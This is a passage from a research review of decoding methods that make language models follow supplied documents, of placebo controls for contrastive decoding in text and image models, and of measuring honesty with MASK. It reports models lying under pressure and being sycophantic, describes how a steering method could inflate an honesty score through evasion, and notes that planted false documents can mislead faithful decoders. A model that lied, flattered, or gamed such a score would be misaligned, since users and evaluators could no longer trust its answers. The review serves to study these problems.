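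CoCoA appears to win on both counts, but its gain of more than 30 points on NQ-Swap is hard to explain from its published formula. The formula interpolates between the model's distributions with and without the document. If a model prefers 1922 to 1971 both with and without the altered passage, interpolation cannot reverse that preference. Jiang and colleagues instead treat CoCoA as extrapolating beyond the document's distribution, with a constant added to the published weight.

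Jiang and colleagues got much worse results with CoCoA than Khandelwal and colleagues did. For Llama 3 8B on NQ, the score rose from 44.6 to 49.3 in Khandelwal and colleagues' runs but fell from 31.6 to 22.2 in Jiang and colleagues' runs. Averaged over Jiang and colleagues' five tests, CoCoA scored below plain decoding on all four of their models, and AdaCAD did so on three. CoCoA's reported gains are weak evidence until someone reconciles the two sets of runs.

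Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, set the strength by combining the divergence between the two outputs with two signals from inside the model: the distance between its internal states and the disagreement between its middle and final layers. The strength averaged 0.84 on tokens that belonged to the answer and 0.25 on words such as "the". On NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B gave the document's answer 88.2% of the time with FIDES, compared with 84.2% with AdaCAD, 81.6% with a fixed strength and 70.2% with plain decoding. They report that FIDES did best in all 18 combinations of model and test, on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and that it also improved on plain decoding on unaltered NQ passages.

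The choice of what to leave out of the reference can matter as much as the strength. In *From Awareness to Adherence*, Lee, Kim and Yoon (2026) applied context-aware decoding to spoken conversations in which the model had to respect something from an earlier exchange, such as an allergy. MiMo-Audio 7B's pass rate fell from 26.0% to 21.0% when they removed the whole history from the reference, but rose to 34.1% when they removed only the exchange to which the model paid most attention. They tuned the method on the same benchmark, which has only 173 conversations for these skills, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

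### Leaving correct answers alone

Even a weak adjustment can change which token comes first. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, use the term "neutral regression" for cases where a passage adds nothing useful but the model abandons a correct answer. Their decoder chooses among three options at each token:

1. If the two distributions are close and the model is confident without the document, it uses the distribution without the document, unchanged.
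2. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the document, it uses the ordinary distribution with the document.
3. If neither condition holds, it uses a contrastive method, by default CoCoA.

With greedy decoding, the first option guarantees the token the model would have chosen without the document. The guarantee therefore covers only steps where the document has little influence. Tao and Agrawal tested three open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on 300 questions with passages that restated a correct answer, 300 with misleading passages and 300 with helpful ones. Their decoder had the best average. It rarely used the contrastive option, and most of the benefit came from choosing between two unsteered distributions.

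In its simplest form, *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every token that appears in the source, which tilts the distribution by rewarding reuse of the document's words. The method never subtracts a reference. When document and memory agreed, the most elaborate version gave Llama 3 8B an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 66.8% for context-aware decoding. On NQ-Swap, that version reached 32.4%, compared with 86.5% for AdaCAD. The question-answering results omit plain decoding, so we can't tell from them whether the method prevents regressions or only causes fewer than its competitors. The bonus also applies to words rather than claims, so a false sentence made from the document's vocabulary would receive it too.

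Lee and colleagues' procedure, Accept-or-Repair, checks a whole answer before using contrastive decoding. It first samples a plain answer and keeps it if the same words occur in the passage. If they don't, it samples an answer without the passage to find out what the model remembers. It then tries contrastive decoding up to twice and returns the first answer whose words occur in the passage. If both attempts fail, it may still return one of them, but not one that repeats the remembered answer when the passage favours another.

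The table shows average results across six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The contradicting passages come from NQ-Swap and FaithEval, a multiple-choice test described below. The strict prompt is an instruction to answer only from the passage.

| Method | Contradicting passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Strict prompt | 62.5 | 74.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
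| Strict prompt with context-aware decoding | 69.9 | 71.1 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| No-worse context-aware decoding | 60.6 | 74.8 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 |

Tao and Agrawal's decoder did no harm in this comparison, but it hardly changed anything. On ordinary passages, Accept-or-Repair made 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong, while context-aware decoding made 12.2% of them wrong. Much of Accept-or-Repair's benefit comes from the check. When Lee and colleagues replaced the contrastive attempts with ordinary samples under the strict prompt, the average of the two columns was still 71.9, compared with 67.5 for plain sampling and 74.9 for the full method. The check matches words, so it suits short answers taken directly from a passage and would need replacing for longer or paraphrased ones.

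### Comparisons with prompting and training

The strict prompt raised scores on contradicting passages less than context-aware decoding did, but it barely lowered scores on ordinary passages. The ranking changed on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the average over both kinds of passage was 68.9 for both plain sampling and context-aware decoding, and 73.4 for the strict prompt. Only Accept-or-Repair scored higher, at 78.2.

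In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also compared steering with training. Some of their exact-match scores for Llama 3.1 8B appear below. ConFiQA, like NQ-Swap, uses altered passages, and SQuAD uses ordinary ones. CANOE and ProbeRAG involve training the model to follow its documents.

| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA (single facts) | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 53.1 | 49.0 | 46.0 |
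| Context-aware decoding | 42.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| AdaCAD | 47.7 | 48.1 | 51.2 |
| Opinion-style prompt | 15.1 | 67.4 | 47.7 |
| CANOE | 56.3 | 77.7 | 49.7 |
| ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 91.7 | 53.3 |

Training clearly works better on the contradicting passages, although ProbeRAG, Gao and colleagues' own method, also uses GPT-4o to split each passage into separate facts and filters out the irrelevant ones. The results are more mixed on Qwen3 8B, where AdaCAD raised the FaithEval score from 23.8 to 58.2 and had the best SQuAD score of all the methods, at 67.4.

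These results conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who found that context-aware decoding raised the average FaithEval score from 63.6 to 73.7. Lee and colleagues scored which option the model chose, while Gao and colleagues compared the text of its answers, which lowers scores for the copying and truncation that steering causes. Yu and colleagues also tested Gao and colleagues' trained method, under the name CLEAR. On NQ-Swap with Llama 3 8B, it scored 82.5, below both AdaCAD and Yu and colleagues' own decoder. Each group's method came first in its own paper, so it remains unclear whether training or steering works better.

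### False and irrelevant documents

All the scores on contradicting passages measure how closely a model follows the supplied text. One FaithEval question, for example, is which of four things would most likely form a fossil, and its passage emphasises the role of minerals. Qwen3-14B answered "a bone", which is true, but the test marked it wrong. Accept-or-Repair detected that the model also gave this answer without the passage, blocked it, and returned "a mineral", which the test marked correct. Whenever the model's own answer was right, a gain on such a question makes the output less factually accurate.

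Whether faithfulness to supplied documents makes a system safer depends on the quality of those documents, which these tests do not measure. Lee and colleagues warn that an answer supported by a passage may still be wrong. Yu and colleagues write that their decoder "can faithfully follow wrong evidence".

In their benchmark, TriState-Bench, Jiang and colleagues reversed the scoring. They first asked each model about a fact in three ways without a document. For facts that the model got right, they then supplied a passage with a false answer and counted only the true answer as correct. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

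| Model | Plain decoding | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD | Jiang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.0 |

When the supplied passage is false, plain decoding already gets almost every answer wrong. All of these models name Paris as the capital of France when asked without a passage, but they answer Lyon when given a passage that names Lyon. Context-aware decoding reduces the number of correct answers only slightly because plain decoding produces so few.

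Jiang and colleagues also varied the total weight on the document, from 0 (no document) through 1 (plain decoding) to 2 (steering at strength 1). When the document was true and the model's memory was wrong, accuracy peaked near 1. When the document was false and the model's memory was right, accuracy fell steadily as the weight rose, nearly reaching zero just above 1. On these tests, going beyond plain decoding made the models worse at using true documents and did not help them resist false ones.

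Their own method compares the probability of the top token with and without the document. If the document makes the model more confident, the decoder shifts towards the document. Otherwise, it shifts back towards the model's memory. This recovers some correct answers, but the models still get at least two-thirds of these questions wrong. Models can also do worse with this method when the documents are sound. On NQ, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

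A passage can mislead without stating a false answer. One of Tao and Agrawal's passages, about when the United States normalised relations with China, mentions "a major announcement in 1978", but the correct date is January 1, 1979. Llama and Ministral models often stopped answering correctly when given passages like this, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. Tao and Agrawal couldn't test steering on the OpenAI models because the company doesn't provide the necessary logits.

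Irrelevant documents are easier to resist because they don't suggest an answer. Yu and colleagues mixed random documents into search results until half the results were irrelevant. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell by 12.8 points with plain decoding, 14.1 with context-aware decoding and 5.7 with FIDES. The model's internal signals were weaker for irrelevant text than for a direct contradiction, so FIDES steered less.

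A false document can change a model's output probabilities in the same way as a true one. In the Argentina example, the model's confident answer from training is two World Cup wins, and the document correctly lists three. In the Ireland example, that answer is 1922, and the document wrongly gives 1971. If the probabilities in the two cases match, any rule that uses only those probabilities must treat the cases alike, so it will either reject the correction or accept the falsehood. Jiang and colleagues' partial success shows that confidence carries some information, but separating the two cases reliably requires evidence about the source. Without that evidence, making the model follow documents more closely also makes it easier to mislead with a planted false document.

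## Replications and control experiments on factual accuracy

A steered model can outscore an unsteered one for reasons unrelated to the reference distribution. Steering tends to sharpen a model's probabilities, it usually comes with a plausibility constraint, and it may push every answer in the same direction. Each of these can raise a test score without making the model better at telling true from false. A control experiment can test for this, much as a placebo does in a medical trial, by imitating one side effect of steering without using any information from the reference. If the control raises the score as much as steering does, the gain from steering is not evidence that the reference helped.

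### DoLa and its original results

For each token, DoLa selects the early layer whose output differs most from the final layer's, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It subtracts the early layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's and applies softmax to the tokens that pass the plausibility constraint. DoLa searches only one block of layers, which Chuang and colleagues chose for each test using separate questions.

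The DoLa paper tested the first Llama models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, mainly on TruthfulQA. In the multiple-choice version, the model scores supplied answers instead of writing its own. A program adds up the model's scores for the tokens of each answer and compares the totals. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single best answer gets the highest total, and MC2 is the share of the probability that goes to correct answers. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DoLa raised MC1 from 25.6% to 32.2% and MC2 from 40.6% to 63.8%. On the three larger models, MC2 rose by 13 to 22 points, while MC1 barely changed.

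Scores on FACTOR, where the model must pick the true continuation of a news or encyclopaedia passage, rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points. Chuang and colleagues also had the models write their own answers to TruthfulQA questions. The share of answers that a fine-tuned GPT-3 rated both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 points.

Chuang and colleagues ran one control of their own, in which they picked the early layer at random. The model did worse than with no steering, so the rule for choosing the layer mattered. They also reported that their method improved MPT-7B, a model from a different family, but not the much smaller GPT-2.

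### The replication

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models of 7 to 72 billion parameters from seven families. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the news questions from FACTOR. For each model they tried four blocks of layers, then six thresholds for the plausibility constraint, and reported the best result, a choice that favours DoLa.

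Da Silva and colleagues also found a flaw in the original scoring. The usual way to score an answer is to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. These are never above zero, so longer answers tend to get lower totals. In the multiple-choice tests, Chuang and colleagues skipped the final softmax and added up the raw differences between layers. Da Silva and colleagues found that these differences were all positive, which gives longer answers higher totals. Suppose a true answer has 12 tokens and a false one has 5. With log-probabilities that average −1.2 and −1.5 per token, the totals are −14.4 and −7.5, so the false answer scores higher. With raw scores that average 2 per token for both, the totals are 24 and 10, so the true answer scores higher only because it is longer. On a number of TruthfulQA questions, the longest answer is correct.

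To test this explanation, Da Silva and colleagues built a placebo that ignores the early layers. They took the final layer's logits, shifted them so that the lowest was zero, added 20 to each, and summed them without softmax. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the placebo can't add knowledge. The table shows MC2 scores in percent.

| Model | No steering | DoLa | DoLa without softmax | Placebo |
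|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.2 | 55.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

The placebo scores within two points of DoLa without softmax, or higher, on every model in the table except OLMo. With softmax restored, DoLa still helps Pythia and the first Llama model, though the Llama gain is about half as large. It has almost no effect on the other small models and lowers the scores of the two largest models shown.

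Even the remaining gain depends on the settings. At the original paper's constraint threshold of 0.1, Llama 7B had an MC1 score of 25.5%, no better than its 25.7% without steering. It reached 31.8% only when Da Silva and colleagues removed the constraint. But on FACTOR, Llama 7B improved from 58% to 63% with the constraint in place. Pythia fell from 51% to 48% on that test, and the other eight models changed by about a percentage point or less.

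DoLa assumes that the right answer gains on the wrong one only in the later layers, as in the Seattle example. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers and found instead that both stayed low for most of the model and then jumped at the same layer. Subtracting an earlier layer therefore raises both and gives little information about which is right.

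These experiments did not establish why the first Llama model and Pythia respond differently. Newer models go through a second stage of training on better text, but this does not explain the late jump in OLMo, because saved copies already had it after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage. The models' responses did not track differences in architecture either.

Da Silva and colleagues could not retest one of the original results, the gain on written answers, because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 model used as the judge. The scoring flaw doesn't affect written answers, so the gain of 12 to 17 points on the first Llama models may be real. We don't know whether newer models would show the same gain, but Da Silva and colleagues cite two other groups that applied DoLa to fine-tuned models and saw little or no improvement.

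More recent work still reports gains. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, found that DoLa raised Mistral 7B's MC2 score from 48.0% to 56.3%, whereas Da Silva and colleagues saw a change of 0.1 points or less on the same model. Sakai and colleagues followed the original evaluation protocol and did not control for answer length, which may explain the difference. They also tried three new rules for choosing the early layer, based on which earlier tokens each layer attends to. The choice of rule mattered on Llama 7B, where scores ranged from 55.4% to 62.8%, but on Mistral, DoLa's rule and the three new ones all scored 56.3% or 56.4%. If the right layer were bringing out factual knowledge, the choice should presumably have mattered more on Mistral.

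### Steering models that describe images

Many more control experiments exist for models that answer questions about images. Such a model has an encoder that turns the picture into a series of image tokens, and a language model that reads them along with the user's text. It sometimes mentions objects that aren't in the picture, often ones that would be common in such a scene. Several methods try to prevent this by subtracting the logits of the same model with a degraded input:

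- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) gives "You are a confused object detector" as an example.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that the early layers treat as least important.

The designers expect the degraded run to hallucinate more. All three methods use the guidance formula and add the plausibility constraint.

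The field relies mainly on two tests, POPE and CHAIR. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is "Yes" for half of them. The other half name absent objects, which come from three lists: random objects, popular ones, and "adversarial" ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. CHAIR compares the objects named in a caption with a list that people made for the photograph. It measures the share of captions that name at least one absent object and the share of object mentions that are wrong.

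Both tests have weaknesses. A model that leans towards "No" can improve its POPE score by saying "Yes" more often, whatever the picture contains. CHAIR recognises only 80 kinds of object, and its scores depend on how the caption is written. *CONCOR* describes an experiment that added adjectives, but no objects, to the opening of a caption. The share of continuations that mentioned an object not in the picture rose from 20.0% to 31.7%, although the continuations were equally long. A decoding method that changes a caption's style can therefore change its CHAIR score without directly affecting the choice of objects.

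### A push towards "Yes"

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) showed in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that this weakness of POPE explains much of VCD's success on the benchmark. With greedy decoding, the open-weight model LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "Yes" to 39.2% of the questions about random objects in photographs from COCO, a large labelled collection. VCD raised this to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about photographs from another collection, GQA, the model already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

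The push toward "Yes" comes from the reference run, in which the model sees only the noisy image. Yin and colleagues found that in this run the model answered "Yes" to just 28.2% of the COCO questions. The noise made it miss objects far more often than imagine them, so subtracting this run mostly lowers the score of "No".

They then designed two placebos, neither of which uses a reference. One adds an instruction to answer "Yes" whenever possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaVA-1.5 7B on COCO.

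| Method | Random objects | Popular objects | Adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| SID | 87.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Instruction to prefer "Yes" | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Near-ties changed to "Yes" | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |

Changing near-ties to "Yes" beat VCD in all three columns, and did so again on LLaVA-1.5 13B and on Qwen-VL 7B.

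### The constraint without the contrast

Many of the original experiments compared steering with ordinary sampling, which is a poor way to answer yes-or-no questions. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a cell phone that isn't there, so sampling still answers "Yes" 8.8% of the time. The plausibility constraint removes any answer with less than a tenth of the top probability. Here the cut-off is 9.12%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and the model answers correctly every time, even without any contrast.

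Yin and colleagues therefore tested sampling with the constraint alone. On the three lists of GQA questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy by 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2 points, compared with 2.8, 1.4 and 1.3 for VCD. Their conclusion that the constraint accounts for nearly all the improvement holds for two of these lists, but not for the first, which asks about random objects. On the 13B model, VCD leads by 0.6 to 1.1 points on every list. VCD also raised the share of "Yes" answers, which may explain part of its lead.

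VCD made captions less accurate in tests by Yin and colleagues. With greedy decoding, 21.6% of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, and adding VCD raised this to 25.4%. With ordinary sampling, the share was 23.2%. It fell to 22.4% with the constraint alone and rose to 25.8% with VCD.

### Reading the correction inside the model

Test scores can't show whether a method responds to hallucinations, because a push that ignores them can produce the same score. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured the correction directly. They asked LLaVA-1.5 7B 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs, once with the normal input and once with the degraded one. After each layer, they passed the model's internal state through its output stage, as DoLa does, and subtracted the logit of "No"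 from the logit of "Yes". The difference between the two runs is the push towards "Yes" that steering adds at strength 1.

They then took the questions to which the unsteered model answers "Yes", about 3,450 correctly and 260 falsely. A method that corrects hallucinations should push the false answers away from "Yes" and leave the true ones alone. The AUC in the table is the chance that the method pushes a randomly chosen false "Yes" further from "Yes" than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance level. The pushes are in logit points, and the typical lead of "Yes" over "No" was 3.16 points.

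| | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Average push on false "Yes" answers | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average push on true "Yes" answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| False "Yes" answers pushed further towards "Yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |

Bendre and colleagues conclude that the correction is unrelated to hallucination. The VCD figures support this. VCD's AUC is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and it multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 28 when the object is absent and by about 37 when it is present. The conclusion is too strong for ICD and SID, whose AUCs are clearly above 0.5. ICD's pushes are so small at this strength, though, that they could rarely change an answer. SID's push is about 1.5 points weaker on false answers than on true ones, but it favours "Yes" in both cases.

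Bendre and colleagues checked whether the weak result could be due to an insensitive test. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the object was present, and used it to build an artificial push against "Yes" when the object was probably absent. The same test gave this push an AUC of about 0.89. They also mixed small amounts of such a push into VCD's and could detect as little as 0.15 points, about 1/24 of VCD's average push.

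The classifier showed that the model has the information a correction would need. By layer 8 of 32, it distinguished present objects from absent ones with an AUC of 0.958. By layer 12, another classifier could predict which questions the model would get wrong. VCD's effect was negligible up to layer 12. It peaked at layer 19, with a shift of almost 18 points towards "Yes" on the false answers, and later layers undid most of it. Bendre and colleagues note that this gap in depth isn't decisive, because each layer adds to the output of earlier layers and a late shift could still use early information. Their reading of the final layer matched the model's answer in all but two cases. This confirms the method at the output, but not that the sizes measured at middle layers are meaningful.

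The proposed explanation for the failure is that the degraded run retains information about which objects are present, and information present in both runs cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A classifier could detect object presence from the degraded run with an AUC of 0.777 for VCD, 0.799 for SID and 0.940 for ICD. The explanation fits ICD well, since ICD leaves the image unchanged, but it fits VCD less well because VCD's noise removes some of the information, which should therefore partly survive the subtraction.

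In their last control on POPE, Bendre and colleagues replaced the push with a single constant for every question. Before this change, VCD and ICD scored 85.0% and SID 85.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding. Using each method's own average push as the constant gave 86.5% for VCD, 86.4% for SID and 84.9% for ICD, so for VCD and SID the variation between questions lowered accuracy overall. The best constant, +0.84 points, scored 86.9%. It was tuned on the test questions, but a single number fitted to 9,000 questions could overfit only slightly.

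### Captions and random noise

Bendre and colleagues also had three models caption 500 photographs. The table shows the percentage of captions that named an absent object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
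| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. The constraint alone beat both contrastive methods on the two newer models, even though those methods include the same constraint. SID was slightly ahead of it on LLaVA, by a margin that could be chance with 500 captions. (The LLaVA scores are more than twice as high as those of Yin and colleagues, probably because the captions could be longer.)

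Bendre and colleagues attribute the improvement to the constraint making sampling more like greedy decoding. In their tests on LLaVA, the vocabulary overlap between sampled and greedy answers rose from 0.34 without the constraint to 0.97 at the strictest setting, which keeps only the most likely token. At the usual setting of 0.1, the overlap was only 0.41. Long answers under the usual constraint therefore still differ considerably from greedy ones, and the benefit may come mainly from excluding improbable tokens.

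The most literal placebo kept the constraint but replaced the difference between the two sets of logits with random numbers of the same average size and spread. With noise matched to VCD, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions named an absent object, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, the figures were 51.5% and 51.8%. The noise was small, so the placebo was close to sampling with the constraint alone, for which the figure was 53.4%, and these results don't show that noise reduces hallucination. The contrast in VCD appears to have cancelled the benefit of its constraint.

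Bendre and colleagues also examined the logits of individual object words. Among the words that appeared in captions, all three methods raised the logits of absent objects more often than they lowered them, on all three models. This comparison is biased, because an absent object is less likely to appear in the caption if the method lowered its logit. Among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, which are a fairer sample, only SID on LLaVA raised the logits of objects in the image and lowered those of absent ones.

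That standard is stricter than necessary. A method helps if it raises real objects more than absent ones, even when it raises both. SID did this on all three models, by an average of 0.70, 0.34 and 0.66 points. With VCD and ICD, the difference was never more than 0.08 points in either direction. On the two newer models, SID's captions were still worse than those from the constraint alone, so its advantage did not lead to fewer hallucinations.

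### Evidence that some contrasts work

Both critical studies tested VCD, ICD and SID. They did not test other methods that subtract a reference, such as AvisC, which alters image tokens according to the attention they receive, or methods that remove the image completely. *CONCOR*, from November 2026, comes closest to a reply. It accepts the criticisms of POPE and CHAIR, then tests whether the contrast helps once the constraint is removed.

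The test consists of 2,000 photographs, each with a list of five objects. In the main version, only one of the five is in the picture, and some of the others often appear in similar scenes. There is no "Yes" answer to favour and no earlier text to influence the choice. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, and its second column gives the share of questions on which the contrast moved the logits in favour of the true object.

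| Method | Favoured the true object | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 71.1% | – | – |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

VCD fails here too, so its contrast has now failed to help in three studies with different designs. The other three methods do much better than the critics' results suggest. Stronger guidance helps only if the contrast usually favors the correct answer. Raising the guidance strength from 1 to 3 increased accuracy to 83.2% for ICD and 87.2% for AvisC, but lowered it to 77.2% for SID and 63.3% for VCD.

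AvisC has the strongest evidence of improving accuracy. On POPE, it raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share of absent objects it reported as present from 8.1% to 7.0%. A uniform shift towards "Yes" or "No" can't produce both changes. AvisC also improved accuracy on all four models tested in *CONCOR*, which came from two families. ICD did not, and it cut accuracy on InstructBLIP 7B from 47.2% to 41.7%.

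*CONCOR* lacks an important control, a comparison with lower-temperature sampling. Even contrasting the model with a reference that gives every token the same probability sharpens the output, and this contrast would favour the true object whenever the model already did. If the accuracy figures come from sampled answers, as the paper's phrase "sampling accuracy" suggests, this sharpening alone would raise them. The comparison would show how much of the gain remains once sharpening is accounted for.

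### Why supplied documents are a different case

The results for images don't carry over directly to context-aware decoding, because that method has no plausibility constraint and open-ended questions have no single word for a blind push to favour. Sharpening also can't explain results where steering changes the model's most probable answer, as when Qwen3-8B switched from 1922 to 1971 in the Ireland example.

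The two kinds of reference also differ in how much information about the answer they retain. A noisy picture of a chair often still looks like a chair, but without the passage, a model has no information about the substituted answers in NQ-Swap. That information is then on only one side of the subtraction and doesn't cancel. When a passage agrees with the model's memory, the information is on both sides and does cancel. This may be why context-aware decoding helped on altered passages and did damage on passages that agreed with the model's memory.

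Experiments with documents still need controls of their own, like the version of Accept-or-Repair that Lee and colleagues ran without contrastive decoding.

### Controls for a convincing study

The comparisons so far suggest which controls would rule out the main alternative explanations.

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| A better decoding rule | Compare with greedy decoding, and with sampling under the constraint alone |
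| Sharper probabilities | Lower the temperature until the unsteered output is equally concentrated |
| A push towards one answer | Replace the contrast with a constant, and report both kinds of error |
| A flaw in the scoring | Apply softmax before adding scores, and check the effect of answer length |
| More tuning | Tune the unsteered model as thoroughly, on questions outside the test |
| Any disturbance of the logits | Add random noise, or the logit differences from an unrelated input |

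Using differences taken from an unrelated input, such as another photograph, would be a stricter placebo than random noise. It would preserve any general preference for certain words and remove only the link to the original picture. None of the studies above reports this test.

Evasive answers also need a check, because the test counts "I have no comment" as truthful. When Chuang and colleagues subtracted the 7-billion-parameter Llama model from the 33-billion one, the share of answers rated truthful rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, and the share that read "I have no comment" rose from 38% to 63%.

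Researchers who find no effect should also show that their test would have detected an effect of a useful size, as Bendre and colleagues did with their artificial push. But their layer-by-layer analysis covers only one model on one test, and DoLa's history shows that a result on one family of models may reveal little about another.

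## Experiments on honesty: saying what the model believes

A model is dishonest when it denies a fact it knows, but not when it repeats a falsehood it has learned. TruthfulQA can't distinguish these cases because it only compares answers with the truth, so a higher score may mean that a model lies less or just that it knows more. With the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues measured accuracy and honesty separately. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The gains of contrastive methods on TruthfulQA are therefore weak evidence that these methods make models more honest.

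### One MASK item, step by step

MASK has 1,500 items, 500 of which Ren and colleagues keep private to check for overfitting. Each item compares the model's answer under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. One item concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. In an invented example of a pressure prompt, the model is the spokesperson for a campaign that claims to have nearly ended poverty, and a reporter asks for the figure. A program then sends the model three neutral questions about the rate. A second language model extracts a figure from each reply, and the program compares the figures.

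| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Is that answer true? | Result in MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% every time | 11.4% | Yes | Honest |
| 11.4% every time | 4% | No | Lie |
| 15% every time | 15% | No | Honest |
| 15% every time | 11.4% | Yes | Lie |
| 11.4% every time | Declines to give a figure | – | Evasive |
| 9%, 11.4%, 15% | 4% | No | No belief |

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and missing beliefs raise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the items in early 2025, for a score of 73.4%, but none of the main models Ren and colleagues compared was explicitly honest on more than 46%. A steering method could raise the score by making a model evasive or its neutral answers inconsistent.

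The measurement has other limits. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched MASK's automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, in a follow-up message that removed the pressure, whether it had just lied, and its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. In about 27% of the items, according to Scale Labs, the prompt privately gives the model the fact and encourages it to tell the user something else, so the "belief" is just what the prompt supplied.

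### What a contrast needs in order to restore honesty

Contrasting two distributions can restore an honest answer only if at least one of them gives that answer a reasonable probability and the two differ mainly in honesty. The invented figures below show why both conditions matter. The reference is the same model with an added instruction to lie, the guidance strength is 1, and each answer counts as a single token. Each cell gives the percentages of honest answers, lies and evasions, in that order.

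| Case | Model under pressure | Reference | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 20 / 70 / 10 | 2 / 90 / 8 | 75 / 20 / 5 |
| Honest answer is rare in both distributions | 0.1 / 89.9 / 10 | 0.1 / 91.9 / 8 | 0.1 / 87.5 / 12.4 |
| Difference is mainly about evasion | 20 / 70 / 10 | 24 / 75 / 1 | 9 / 36 / 55 |

In the last case, the instruction to lie mostly makes the model more direct, so subtracting the reference makes the model more evasive. The model's MASK score would rise from 30% to 64% even though the share of honest answers falls by more than half.

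Context-aware decoding would have a similar problem on items where the prompt supplies the fact. Its reference is the model without the prompt. Because the prompt contains both the fact and the reason to hide it, subtracting the reference would strengthen the influence of both. A better reference would keep the fact in the prompt and change only the pressure to hide it.

Ren and colleagues did not test distribution steering on MASK, and neither did the two groups who later used MASK to test activation steering. The closest direct evidence comes from experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the evidence contradicts them.

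### Contrasting a neutral question with a leading one

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, added false suggestions to questions about images. "Is there a dog in the image?" became "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't" when the image did contain a dog. To counter the suggestion, their method has a language model rewrite the question neutrally and then computes

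(1 + α) × (logit with the neutral question) − α × (logit with the leading question).

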